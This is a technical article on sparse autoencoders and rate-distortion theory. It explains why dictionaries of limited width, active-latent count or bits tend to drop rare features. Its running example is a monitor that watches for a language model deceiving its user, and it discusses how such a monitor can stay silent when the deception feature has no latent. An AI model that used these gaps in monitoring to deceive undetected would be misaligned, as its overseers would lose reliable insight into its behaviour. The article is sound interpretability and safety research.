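# Which safety-relevant features survive when sparse dictionaries have a limited budget

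## What is a sparse dictionary, and what budgets limit it?

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions, learned from data, that researchers use to describe a neural network's internal state. The state is a long row of numbers, and researchers write this row as a weighted sum of a few directions out of the thousands or millions in the dictionary. To learn the dictionary, they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the larger network's internal states while using only a few of its own units at a time. Since 2023 they have applied SAEs to language models, hoping that single directions will stand for things a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program, or a lie.

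If one unit of the dictionary becomes active whenever a language model deceives a user, an alarm for deception only has to monitor that unit. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give some reason to think this could work. They trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, and found units that respond to text about secrecy, manipulation and treacherous turns. But although the model could list every London borough when asked, they found units for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, which had about 34 million units. A missing unit for a borough matters little, but if the unit for deception is missing, the alarm stays silent whether or not the model is deceiving a user.

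A description of limited length has to leave something out. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates a description's length to its accuracy, predicts what will be left out. To apply it to SAEs, we need to be clear about what an SAE does and which budget limits it.

### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, the activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for tests, the vector has 768 entries. A feature is a property that the model itself represents in this vector, such as "this text is in French". Most SAE work assumes that each feature has a direction of its own and that the activation is roughly a sum:

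$$x \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength on the current token. Most features have zero strength on most tokens. The assumption may not hold everywhere. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes days of the week that form a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and researchers still dispute whether such a circle is one feature or several.

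A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles. Models appear to represent many more features than that by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each present with probability $p$, share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so the number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, that is one token in 10,000, and a nonlinear decoder can recover about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder, which can only scale and shift $h$, recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Sharing therefore works well when the features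 are rare and the decoder is nonlinear.

### How an SAE works

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by squeezing it through a middle layer with few dimensions. An SAE may have a middle layer wider than its input, as *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, explains in its primer; the restriction is that only a few units may be nonzero at once. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) divides the procedure into encoding, sparsification and reconstruction, which in symbols are

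$$a = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The activation $x$ has $d$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one for each unit, and together with the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ it turns $x$ into $m$ scores $a$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, which gives the sparse code $z$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry of $z$ by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds the results and a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, scaled here to length 1, are the dictionary.

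*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the units of the SAE latents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both these units and the properties that the model represents, which assumes that the two match. Separate words are worth keeping here because whether they match is the point at issue.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\;\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\;\right]$$

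The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over all tokens in the training text. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, or distortion. The second is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, since none of the $z_j$ is negative. The penalty sets most latents to zero, but it also makes the remaining activations too small. TopK avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty, keeping the $k$ largest scores on each token and setting the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK partly because it lets the experimenter choose the number of active latents directly.

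The loss does not account for what a feature means or how much it matters. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a feature that is active on one token in ten million rarely contributes to it, which largely explains the cutoff for rare features. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct stays in the residual, $x - \hat{x}$.

### Width, active latents and bits

An SAE's budget can mean any of three quantities. The first is its width $m$, the number of latents. The second is L0, the average number of latents active on one token. The third is the number of bits needed to send the code $z$ to someone who already has the dictionary.

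A dictionary's width limits how many different things can have a latent, and wider dictionaries take more compute to train. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute grows with the product of width and training steps. Wider dictionaries also need more steps. For TopK dictionaries on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grows roughly as width to the power 0.65. Together, these relations imply that doubling the width about triples the compute. For Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Eight billion tokens from a single site in the 9-billion-parameter model took up roughly 100 tebibytes. Google has since released a successor, which according to *A Mechanistic Investigation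 of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) covers the whole Gemma 3 family up to 27 billion parameters. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of Sonnet's features with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

A dictionary's stated width can also overstate how many latents it can use. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues kept the dead share to 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary, so it had more working latents than the larger one. However, a latent for something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead even if it worked as intended.

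L0 limits how many latents can be active together. A higher L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction but makes the code harder to read, because someone who inspects a token has to make sense of every active latent. In the Sonnet dictionaries, that meant up to about 300 latents. As L0 approaches $d$, the code becomes as hard to read as the activation it replaced. At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by having a latent for every possible activation, but would explain nothing. A limit on L0 can also hide a feature that has a latent. If $k$ is 32 and the deception latent has the 33rd largest score on some token, TopK sets it to zero.

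For the cost in bits, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper bound:

$$\text{bits per token} \;\lesssim\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

Each active latent needs $\log_2 m$ bits to identify it among the $m$ candidates and $B$ bits to record its strength. For a public GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits of precision, this comes to 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the 768 raw numbers at the same precision. A billion tokens would take about 176 gigabytes to store as latents and 672 as raw numbers. This comparison slightly favors the SAE, since its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

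The same formula shows why the lowest L0 need not give the shortest code. An extreme dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and activate only one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits per token. That figure looks like an error, because their own bound gives about 2,006, but both numbers are higher than 1,405. At ordinary sizes, doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary adds one bit per active latent, less than 5% of the total, while one more active latent adds about 22 bits. Extra width adds few bits but requires a lot of compute, so a dictionary that makes good use of one budget may waste another.

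Information theorists measure the rate of a code in bits. SAE papers more often plot distortion against L0, which is easier to count, but use bits when designs differ too much for L0 to compare them fairly. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), for instance, compares codes made of single directions with codes made of small blocks of directions, using activations from an image model. It measures how many bits each code needs at a fixed distortion.

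### What can happen to a feature

The table lists the possible outcomes when the operator of the deception alarm looks for a given property in a dictionary of limited size.

| Fate | What the dictionary contains | What the alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Own latent | One latent that is active when the feature is | Works |
| Splitting | Several narrower latents in place of a general one | Works if the operator finds and combines them |
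| General latent with gaps (absorption) | A general latent that is silent on some cases, which narrower latents cover | Misses those cases |
| Hedging | A latent that mixes the feature with others | Gives a blurred signal |
| Omission | No latent; the feature's contribution stays in the residual | Stays silent |
| Absence from the model | Nothing, because the activations do not carry the property | Stays silent with any dictionary |

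Templeton and colleagues found a single San Francisco latent in a dictionary with one million latents. It split into two latents in the dictionary with four million and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, which looks like omission.

Hedging instead arises when a dictionary is too narrow to give two correlated features a latent each. The latent for one feature can then lower the reconstruction error by mixing in part of the feature that has no latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) suspect in *Feature Hedging* that this is normal in SAEs on language models, since nearly every feature correlates with some other and no dictionary so far seems wide enough for all of them.

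Losing a dedicated latent does not necessarily erase the information. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. It therefore makes sense to say that a feature survives if one latent, or a small set of latents, signals it reliably. A classifier that reads many latents at once can do better still. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that such classifiers performed about the same or slightly worse at detecting deception when they read a Gemma 2 model's SAE latents instead of its raw activations. That result is possible even if the SAE has no dedicated deception latent.

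When a dictionary lacks a feature, only an outside test can show whether the model lacks it too. For the London boroughs, asking the model was enough. The more common test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. Shi and colleagues report a study of chess-playing models in which probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategic concepts. The dictionaries did worst on the same 6, so part of the weakness probably lay in the model. But a failed probe does not prove that the model lacks a feature. In the two-feature example above, a linear reader misses half the variance of a feature that is present.

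### The word "absorption"

In the SAE literature, "absorption" means that a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. This is the reverse of everyday usage, in which the large thing absorbs the small one, so a reader told that a safety feature "was absorbed" may picture a rare feature vanishing into a common one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption*. In their example, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" is active there and also carries the "starts with S" direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a latent for female names that turns into one for all female names except Lily.

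In each case, the specific feature keeps its latent, and the general feature's latent misses some cases. For the alarm, absorption would mean that a general deception latent misses, say, flattery, because flattery has its own latent. A rare feature that fades into a common one is a case of hedging or omission. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging gets worse as the dictionary narrows, while absorption gets worse as it widens, so confusing the two leads to the wrong remedy.

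### Safety-relevant and rare are different properties

A feature's safety relevance depends on what could follow from it, not on how often it occurs in a given body of text, and many safety-relevant themes are common. Templeton and colleagues thought it unsurprising that Sonnet had features for betrayal and sycophancy, given how many stories about traitors and yes-men are in its training data. Their secrecy latent comes from the smallest of their three dictionaries and their biological weapons latent from the largest, although they do not say whether the smaller dictionaries lacked a latent for biological weapons.

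The two properties may well coincide in the case the alarm is meant to detect, when the model misleads the person it is talking to. The same paper stresses that knowing about lies is different from telling one, and a latent that is active on spy novels may not be active when the model itself is lying. The dictionaries were trained on text that included no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with its users. If the model represents its own deception with a different feature from deception in stories, that feature could have been very rare in the SAE's training data, or missing from it, even though deception in general was common there.

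## Which features does an optimal code drop first?

How much rarity lowers a feature's value depends on whether bits or latents are limited. If two features are equally strong, but one occurs once in a thousand tokens and the other once in a billion, the rarer one is worth about a third as much per bit and a millionth as much per latent. Both figures follow from Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory.

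### The rate-distortion function

Let $X$ be the thing to describe, $\hat{X}$ its reconstruction, and $d(X,\hat{X})$ a measure of the error. The rate-distortion function $R(D)$ is the smallest number of bits per symbol with which any code can keep the average error at or below $D$. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, define it as

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X}).$$

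The mutual information $I(X;\hat{X})$ is the number of bits that the reconstruction gives about the original. The minimum is over all rules for choosing a reconstruction, including random ones. The best rule meets the error limit with as few of these bits as possible, since any more would be wasted.

*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) illustrates the definition with a fair coin. A code can record the first of every two tosses and guess the second. This uses 0.5 bits per toss and gets 25% of the tosses wrong. The rate-distortion function at 25% error is 0.189 bits per toss. No code for two tosses reaches that rate, but codes that describe long sequences of tosses together can get arbitrarily close to it.

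### Gaussian components

Now take several independent quantities, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, and count the total squared error as the distortion. The optimal code sets a single level $\theta$ for all of them:

$$D_i = \min(\theta,\ \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right).$$

Information theorists call $\theta$ the water level and the rule reverse water-filling. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024) states it formally. If three components have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and the water level is 0.5, they get 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits. The decoder replaces the third component with its average value.

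Each bit cuts a component's squared error to a quarter, so a bit removes the most error where the most remains. The component with variance 0.25 gets nothing until the error in each of the other two has fallen to 0.25, by which time they have 2 bits and 1 bit. *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) concludes more generally that at low rates the optimal code sends no information about the components with the lowest variance.

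A feature that adds $a$ to the activation with probability $p$, and nothing otherwise, has variance $p(1-p)a^2$, or about $pa^2$ if it is rare. If features were Gaussian, the bits each received would therefore depend on $pa^2$, and rare features would get far fewer. But a Gaussian component takes a new value on every token, while a rare feature is nearly always off. Weidmann and Vetterli (2012) stress in *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources* that reverse water-filling chooses the components in advance from their statistics, whereas a code for sparse data can choose which entries to describe after seeing each sample.

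### Symbols that never appear in the reconstruction

There is a version of water-filling for discrete symbols, where the distortion is the probability of getting the symbol wrong. Equitz and Cover credit it to Erokhin and Pinkston. If symbol $x$ occurs with probability $p(x)$, the optimal code outputs it with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x)-\lambda)}{\sum_{x'} \max(0,\ p(x')-\lambda)}.$$

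The level $\lambda$ rises with the permitted error. A symbol with probability below $\lambda$ never appears in the reconstruction, and the code always replaces it with a more common one.

Take four symbols with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. Describing them without error takes 1.34 bits per symbol. For small errors, *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime* (2011) gives $\lambda = D/(m-1)$ and

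$$R(D) = H(X) - h(D) - D\log_2(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of symbols, $H(X)$ is the error-free rate, and $h(D) = D\log_2\frac1D + (1-D)\log_2\frac1{1-D}$ is the entropy of an event with probability $D$. At an error of 3%, the level reaches 0.01 and the rarest symbol drops out. The rate is then $1.342 - 0.194 - 0.048 = 1.10$ bits, so the code still spends 82% of the original bits when it gives up on that symbol altogether.

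The formulas for larger errors give the rest of the sequence.

| Permitted error | Bits per symbol | Symbols the code still outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | All four |
| 3% | 1.10 | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.6 and 0.3 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.6 |

An optimal code always drops symbols in the same order. As *Envelopes of upper bounds for nonbinary constant-weight and constant-composition codes* (2026) describes it, the code drops the least probable symbols one by one as the permitted error grows, and the rate reaches zero once always guessing the most common symbol is good enough.

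The code also makes errors on the symbols it keeps. At 3% average error, it gets the most common symbol wrong on 0.6% of its occurrences, the next most common on 2.3%, and the 9% symbol on about 10%. An alarm operator who knows only the average error therefore knows very little about how often the code misses the one symbol that matters.

### On-off features under a bit budget

In that example exactly one symbol occurs at a time, but a token can carry many features at once, so a better model for SAEs lets each feature be on or off separately. The derivation below is based on the textbook results above and is not a published theorem about SAEs.

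Suppose feature $i$ is on with probability $p_i$, below one half, independently of the others. When it is on, it adds a vector of length $a_i$ to the activation, and the vectors of different features are at right angles. Getting a feature wrong then adds $a_i^2$ to the squared error, whatever happens to the other features. If the code gets feature $i$ wrong with probability $D_i$, Krishnamachari's formula for an on-off source gives the bits it needs as $h(p_i) - h(D_i)$. The best code minimises

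$$\sum_i \Big[\,h(p_i) - h(D_i) + s\,a_i^2\,D_i\,\Big], \qquad 0 \le D_i \le p_i.$$

Here $s$ is the number of bits worth spending to remove one unit of squared error. A tight bit budget means a small $s$.

Each term of the sum involves only one $D_i$, so it is enough to solve for one feature and drop the index. The slope of $h(D)$ is $\log_2\frac{1-D}{D}$. Setting it equal to $s a^2$ gives the error at which further bits stop paying for themselves:

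$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+2^{s a^2}}.$$

A decoder that always answers "off" is wrong only when the feature is on, so it achieves an error of $p$ without any bits. If $D^*$ is no smaller than $p$, there is nothing worth buying. A feature gets bits only if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+2^{s a^2}}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a^2 > \frac{1}{s}\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With $s = 10$, an optimal code assigns bits to a feature with $a^2 = 1$ if the feature occurs more than about once in a thousand tokens. The cutoff is about once in a million at $a^2 = 2$ and about once in a billion at $a^2 = 3$, so the squared magnitude needed to get bits grows only with the logarithm of the feature's rarity.

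The logarithm appears because rarity reduces both the bits a feature takes and the error it removes. Reporting every occurrence of a rare feature takes $h(p) \approx p\,(\log_2\frac1p + 1.44)$ bits per token and removes $pa^2$ of squared error. The factor $p$ cancels in the ratio, leaving the number of bits needed to report one occurrence, which is about 11.4 for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens and 31.3 for one that occurs once in a billion. At the cutoff, the figures for the first small amount of rate are 10.0 and 29.9, which gives the factor of three.

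The cutoff depends on the slope of the rate-distortion curve at $D = p$. Krishnamachari's formula for the slope is $\log_2\frac{1-D}{D}$, which is about 10 at $D = p$ for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens. He also remarks that the slope falls to zero as $D$ approaches $p$, but under his formula this happens only when $p = \frac12$. *Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over Unknown Channels* (2026) has the same slope formula, and gives the probability that the optimal code outputs "on" as $\frac{p-D}{1-2D}$, which is zero at $D = p$ as the derivation requires.

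The general optimality conditions offer a second check. Staying silent is optimal as long as

$$(1-p)\,2^{-s a^2} + p\,2^{\,s a^2} \le 1,$$

and solving this for $p$ gives the same cutoff. The derivation also restricts the decoder to "on" and "off". A decoder that could output values in between would do slightly better, but for rare features this barely moves the cutoff.

A feature can receive some bits and still be detected unreliably. With $s = 10$ and $a^2 = 1$, the code misses about 10% of the occurrences of a feature that is on once in a hundred tokens, and about half the occurrences of one that is on once in five hundred. Only about one in a thousand of its "on" outputs is wrong. For the deception alarm, saving bits would therefore lead mainly to missed cases and rarely to false alarms.

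### On-off features under a width budget

An SAE latent takes up a place in the dictionary even if it never becomes active, whereas a good code uses bits on a rare feature mostly when it occurs. Suppose the SAE's width gives it $m$ places, each of which can hold one feature perfectly. Leaving out a feature that occurs with probability $p$ and magnitude $a$ adds about $pa^2$ to the average squared error, so the best dictionary keeps the $m$ features with the largest $pa^2$. This is the same ranking as Gaussian water-filling, and for a given $a$, the value of including a feature is proportional to $p$.

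Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove the version of this with equal magnitudes. They assume concept directions of length 1 at right angles, and a dictionary in which each latent stands for a single concept. Every omitted concept then costs exactly its probability in distortion. They measure the rate as the average number of active latents, and find that

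$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0,$$

where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. If a token contains 50 concepts on average and the dictionary reports 40, the squared error is 10. It makes no difference whether the missing 10 come from a few common concepts or a great many rare ones. (A dictionary that may mix concepts can beat this trade when they often occur together, as the same paper shows.)

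A budget on the average number of active latents (L0) does not penalise rarity. A feature that fires with probability $p$ and magnitude $a$ uses an average of $p$ active latents per token and reduces reconstruction error by $pa^2$, or $a^2$ per active latent. The same pair of features therefore fares very differently under each budget.

| Scarce resource | Squared error removed per unit | Disadvantage of $p = 10^{-9}$ against $p = 10^{-3}$ |
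|---|---|---|
| Width | $p\,a^2$ | 1,000,000 times |
| Bits | $a^2 / \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$ | About 3 times |
| Average active latents | $a^2$ | None |

A wider dictionary reaches rare features only after covering all the more common ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that in three TopK SAEs, a latent's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank raised to a power of 1.0 to 1.2 over the middle of the range, and fell faster among the least-used latents. If the model's features follow the same law and have equal magnitudes, moving the cutoff from once in a thousand tokens to once in a billion takes a dictionary 100,000 to a million times wider. This extrapolation is rough because the law describes latents that an SAE has already learned and is little evidence about features that it missed.

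The estimate also assumes one latent per feature, but giving more latents to a common feature that takes many forms may keep lowering the error. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this case. The frequency $p_i$ of a feature falls with its rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives feature $i$ latents in proportion to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the common features keep taking new latents, and the number of features with any latent grows only as width to the power $(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the steepest of the measured exponents, and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times wider covers about 8.3 times as many features rather than ten times as many, a small loss next to the factor of a million.

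### What an importance weight can rescue

Nothing in rate-distortion theory requires all errors to count equally. Designers of audio formats such as MP3 weight errors by how audible they are, and a safety team could likewise weight errors by how much harm could follow from them. Let $w$ be a number that multiplies the squared error caused by getting one feature wrong. (It has nothing to do with the direction $w_i$.) The weight simply replaces $a^2$ with $wa^2$ in both rules. Under a bit budget, the feature gets bits if

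$$w > \frac{1}{s\,a^2}\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Under a width budget, let $v$ be the value of $pa^2$ for the least valuable feature that still has a latent. The weighted feature takes its place if

$$w > \frac{v}{p\,a^2}.$$

The next table uses $s = 10$, $a^2 = 1$ and $v = 10^{-3}$. With these values, an unweighted feature must occur about once in a thousand tokens to be kept under either budget.

| Frequency of the feature | Weight needed for bits | Weight needed for a latent |
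|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.3 | 10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.0 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3.0 | 1,000,000 |

Under the bit budget, these weights only bring the feature to the cutoff, where the code still misses nearly every occurrence. Catching 99% of the occurrences of the one-in-a-billion feature takes a still modest weight of about 3.7. Under the width budget, the weight must be very large, because a moderate increase in importance cannot make up for a millionfold difference in frequency. Tripling the weight on deception errors would therefore make a big difference under the bit budget and almost none under the width budget.

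The product $wpa^2$ alone determines which features get a latent, so making a feature a thousand times more common in the training text changes its ranking as much as giving it a weight of a thousand. Both methods require knowing which tokens carry the feature.

### Why a rare feature has no cheap, blurry version

The first bit used to encode a Gaussian component removes three quarters of the squared error, so a small budget gives a rough but usable version. Weidmann and Vetterli show that very sparse binary sources behave differently. They prove that the curve of error against rate, with error divided by its maximum, $p$, and rate by its maximum, $h(p)$, approaches a straight line as $p$ goes to zero.

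The curve approaches a straight line slowly as features get rarer, but it is already close to straight for features of realistic rarity. At half the maximum error, a straight line would require 50% of the full rate. The true figure is 19% for a fair coin, 46% for an event that happens once in a thousand tokens, and 48% for one that happens once in a billion.

Weidmann and Vetterli conclude that such a source needs no elaborate lossy encoder at intermediate rates. An encoder can list the exact positions of the ones, in order, until the bits run out. With half the bits needed to list every occurrence of a rare feature, it reports roughly half of them correctly and omits the rest. Even a more elaborate encoder could hardly use a small budget to give a faint signal on every occurrence instead.

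A nearly straight curve also makes the cutoff almost abrupt. For a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens, the ideal code reports none of the occurrences at the cutoff and 99% of them when $a^2$ is about 22% above it. For a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens, $a^2$ must be about 67% above the cutoff to reach 99%.

Real features also vary in strength, which an on-off model leaves out. *On the rate distortion function of Bernoulli Gaussian sequences* (Chang, 2009) studies a signal that is usually zero and otherwise takes a Gaussian value. A simple code first lists the positions of the nonzero entries, using $h(p)$ bits per signal entry, and then describes their values. Chang proves a lower bound showing that for sparse signals and small errors, almost no bits can be saved on the positions. Describing each value with a mean squared error of 10% of its variance adds about 1.7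 bits per occurrence, whatever the frequency. The total is about 13 bits per occurrence for the once-in-a-thousand feature and 33 for the once-in-a-billion one, so it still grows logarithmically as features get rarer.

### How far the ideal code is from an SAE

Shannon's limit assumes that the encoder can work on long blocks. Short blocks can need more bits per symbol for the same error. Krishnamachari describes the best code that encodes three symbols in two bits, when each symbol is "on" with probability 0.3. The code has entries only for blocks with at most one "on", and it uses 0.667 bits per symbol, compared with a limit of 0.475 for the same error.

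An SAE describes one token at a time, but a token carries much more information than three coin tosses. *Functional Information, Optimal Channel Simulation and Lossy Source Coding* (Flamich, Hill and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of bits needed to code single samples with variable-length descriptions. If Shannon's limit for a token were 1,405 bits, the size of the GPT-2 description in the compression example, these bounds imply that coding tokens one by one would need at most about 14 more bits. In the paper's theory, the curve for a single on-off feature is exactly the straight line $h(p)(1 - D/p)$, so the near-linearity that Weidmann and Vetterli found does not depend on long blocks.

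A more serious gap is in how bits are counted. The logarithmic rule needs a code that gives common features short codewords and rare ones long codewords. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe such a code, in which an on-off feature takes $h(p)$ bits on average, but their simpler bound of $L_0(B + \log_2 m)$ uses an index of the same length for every latent. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) also counts bits for TopK SAEs with a fixed-length index, which covers every permitted code, including those that the encoder never uses. In its small-scale tests, the SAE that met the error target with the fewest bits usually needed one to three bits more than a lossless reference code.

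If all names have equal length, each new latent makes every name slightly longer. With 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, one more latent adds about 0.004 bits to the description of every token. If the new latent is active once in a billion tokens, that is nearly four million bits per occurrence. The added length per token no longer falls with $p$, but the benefit still does, so this way of counting bits gives the width rule again.

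The bits needed to store the dictionary have a similar effect. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out for large datasets, which is reasonable for the dictionary as a whole. At their precision, a direction in GPT-2 takes 5,376 bits to store, as many as a raw activation. Over a billion tokens, a feature that occurs once in a thousand spreads those bits over a million occurrences, while a feature that occurs once in a billion has to save at least 5,376 bits in a single occurrence to be worth storing. The factor of three holds only when the data are so plentiful that even the rarest feature occurs many times.

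The usual plots of error against L0 don't measure the rate in bits. Neither does *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses the sum of the latents' activations as the rate. A curve of error against either quantity resembles a rate-distortion curve but omits the bits needed to identify which latents are active, so it can make a rare feature seem to need no more bits than a common one.

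Independence is the assumption that most clearly fails for language. If a feature occurs only when a broader feature is on, the code can describe it relative to the broader one. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the number of bits needed then falls to a conditional entropy. A feature that occurs once in a billion cases, but once in every thousand cases of a broader feature, needs about 11 bits per occurrence instead of 31 if the code already includes the broader one. Correlation also encourages hedging, which can harm the rare feature.

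Finally, the derivation assumes the features are known, but an SAE has to learn them. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the eight billion tokens that the Gemma Scope team stored for one site. Even if the dictionary had room for it, eight examples are very few for learning a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the cutoff in a trained SAE could well be higher than the width rule predicts.

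## Do real dictionaries drop rare concepts?

A dictionary of limited width should keep the features with the largest $pa^2$, so among features of similar strength it should cover the common ones and miss the rare ones. Templeton and colleagues tested this on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using three dictionaries for its middle layer.

### How often a concept must occur

They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Each concept had a one-word name with few other meanings, and the names ranged from common to very rare. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the name and noted the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether any of the five explanations singled out the concept. For example, a latent for mid-20th-century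 physicists and "especially" Feynman barely counted as a Feynman latent, while one for such physicists in general did not.

To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the SAE's training data for its name with a space on either side. Common names nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. In between, the chance of having a latent followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. In all three dictionaries, the cutoff frequency, where this chance passes 50%, was slightly below one divided by the number of working (not dead) latents.

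| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Working latents | Cutoff frequency is slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 11.7 million tokens |

The cutoff was similar across the four categories and followed the number of working latents, not the stated width. The largest dictionary was eight times as wide as the middle one, but its cutoff was only about four times lower.

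By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents, 85 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of the latents were again dead, it would need nearly three billion in total. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude short of covering everything in Sonnet.

Some London boroughs have no latent, and the smallest dictionary lacks the earthquake latents found in larger ones. Both cases are consistent with the frequency cutoff, but they are not a test of it because Templeton and colleagues do not give frequencies for either.

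### How well the width rule fits

Templeton and colleagues suggest a link to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. If feature frequencies follow $c/n$ and all features are equally strong, a dictionary with $m$ working latents keeps the top $m$ features, and its cutoff is $c/m$. The cutoff should then halve whenever $m$ doubles, which matches the measurements.

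The width rule does not predict the constant $c$, which is slightly below 1 in the Sonnet results. With $c = 1$ and 11.7 million features, about 17 features would be active on an average token, but the Sonnet dictionaries had up to 300 active latents per token. The way frequencies were counted may explain part of this gap. A latent for a city could stay active for many tokens around one mention, and the search missed any mention followed by a comma or full stop. The cutoff in mentions therefore only roughly indicates the probability $p$ in the width rule.

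With equal strengths, the width rule predicts a sudden step at the cutoff instead of an S-shaped curve. But if strengths vary, a feature gets a latent when $p > v/a^2$, where $v$ is again the value of the least valuable feature kept. Each feature then has its own cutoff, and averaging over many features turns the step into a slope. Errors in the word counts would make the slope more gradual.

The test has two limits when applied to the deception alarm. It used single words, whose frequency is easy to count, but a word search can't show how often a model represents that it is misleading its user. It also counted a concept as having a latent if a suitable one was active on a single prompt, which is a weaker condition than survival. Templeton and colleagues say they had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent responds to every relevant text.

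### Power laws among the latents

A dictionary's own latents offer another check on the rule. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports on three TopK dictionaries from layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. It gives how often each latent was active and its average squared activation, which is close to $pa^2$. The average squared activation fell as a power of rank, with exponents from 1.03 to 1.27. Keeping only the top latents of a trained dictionary by squared activation gave a better reconstruction than keeping only the top latents by frequency, as the width rule predicts.

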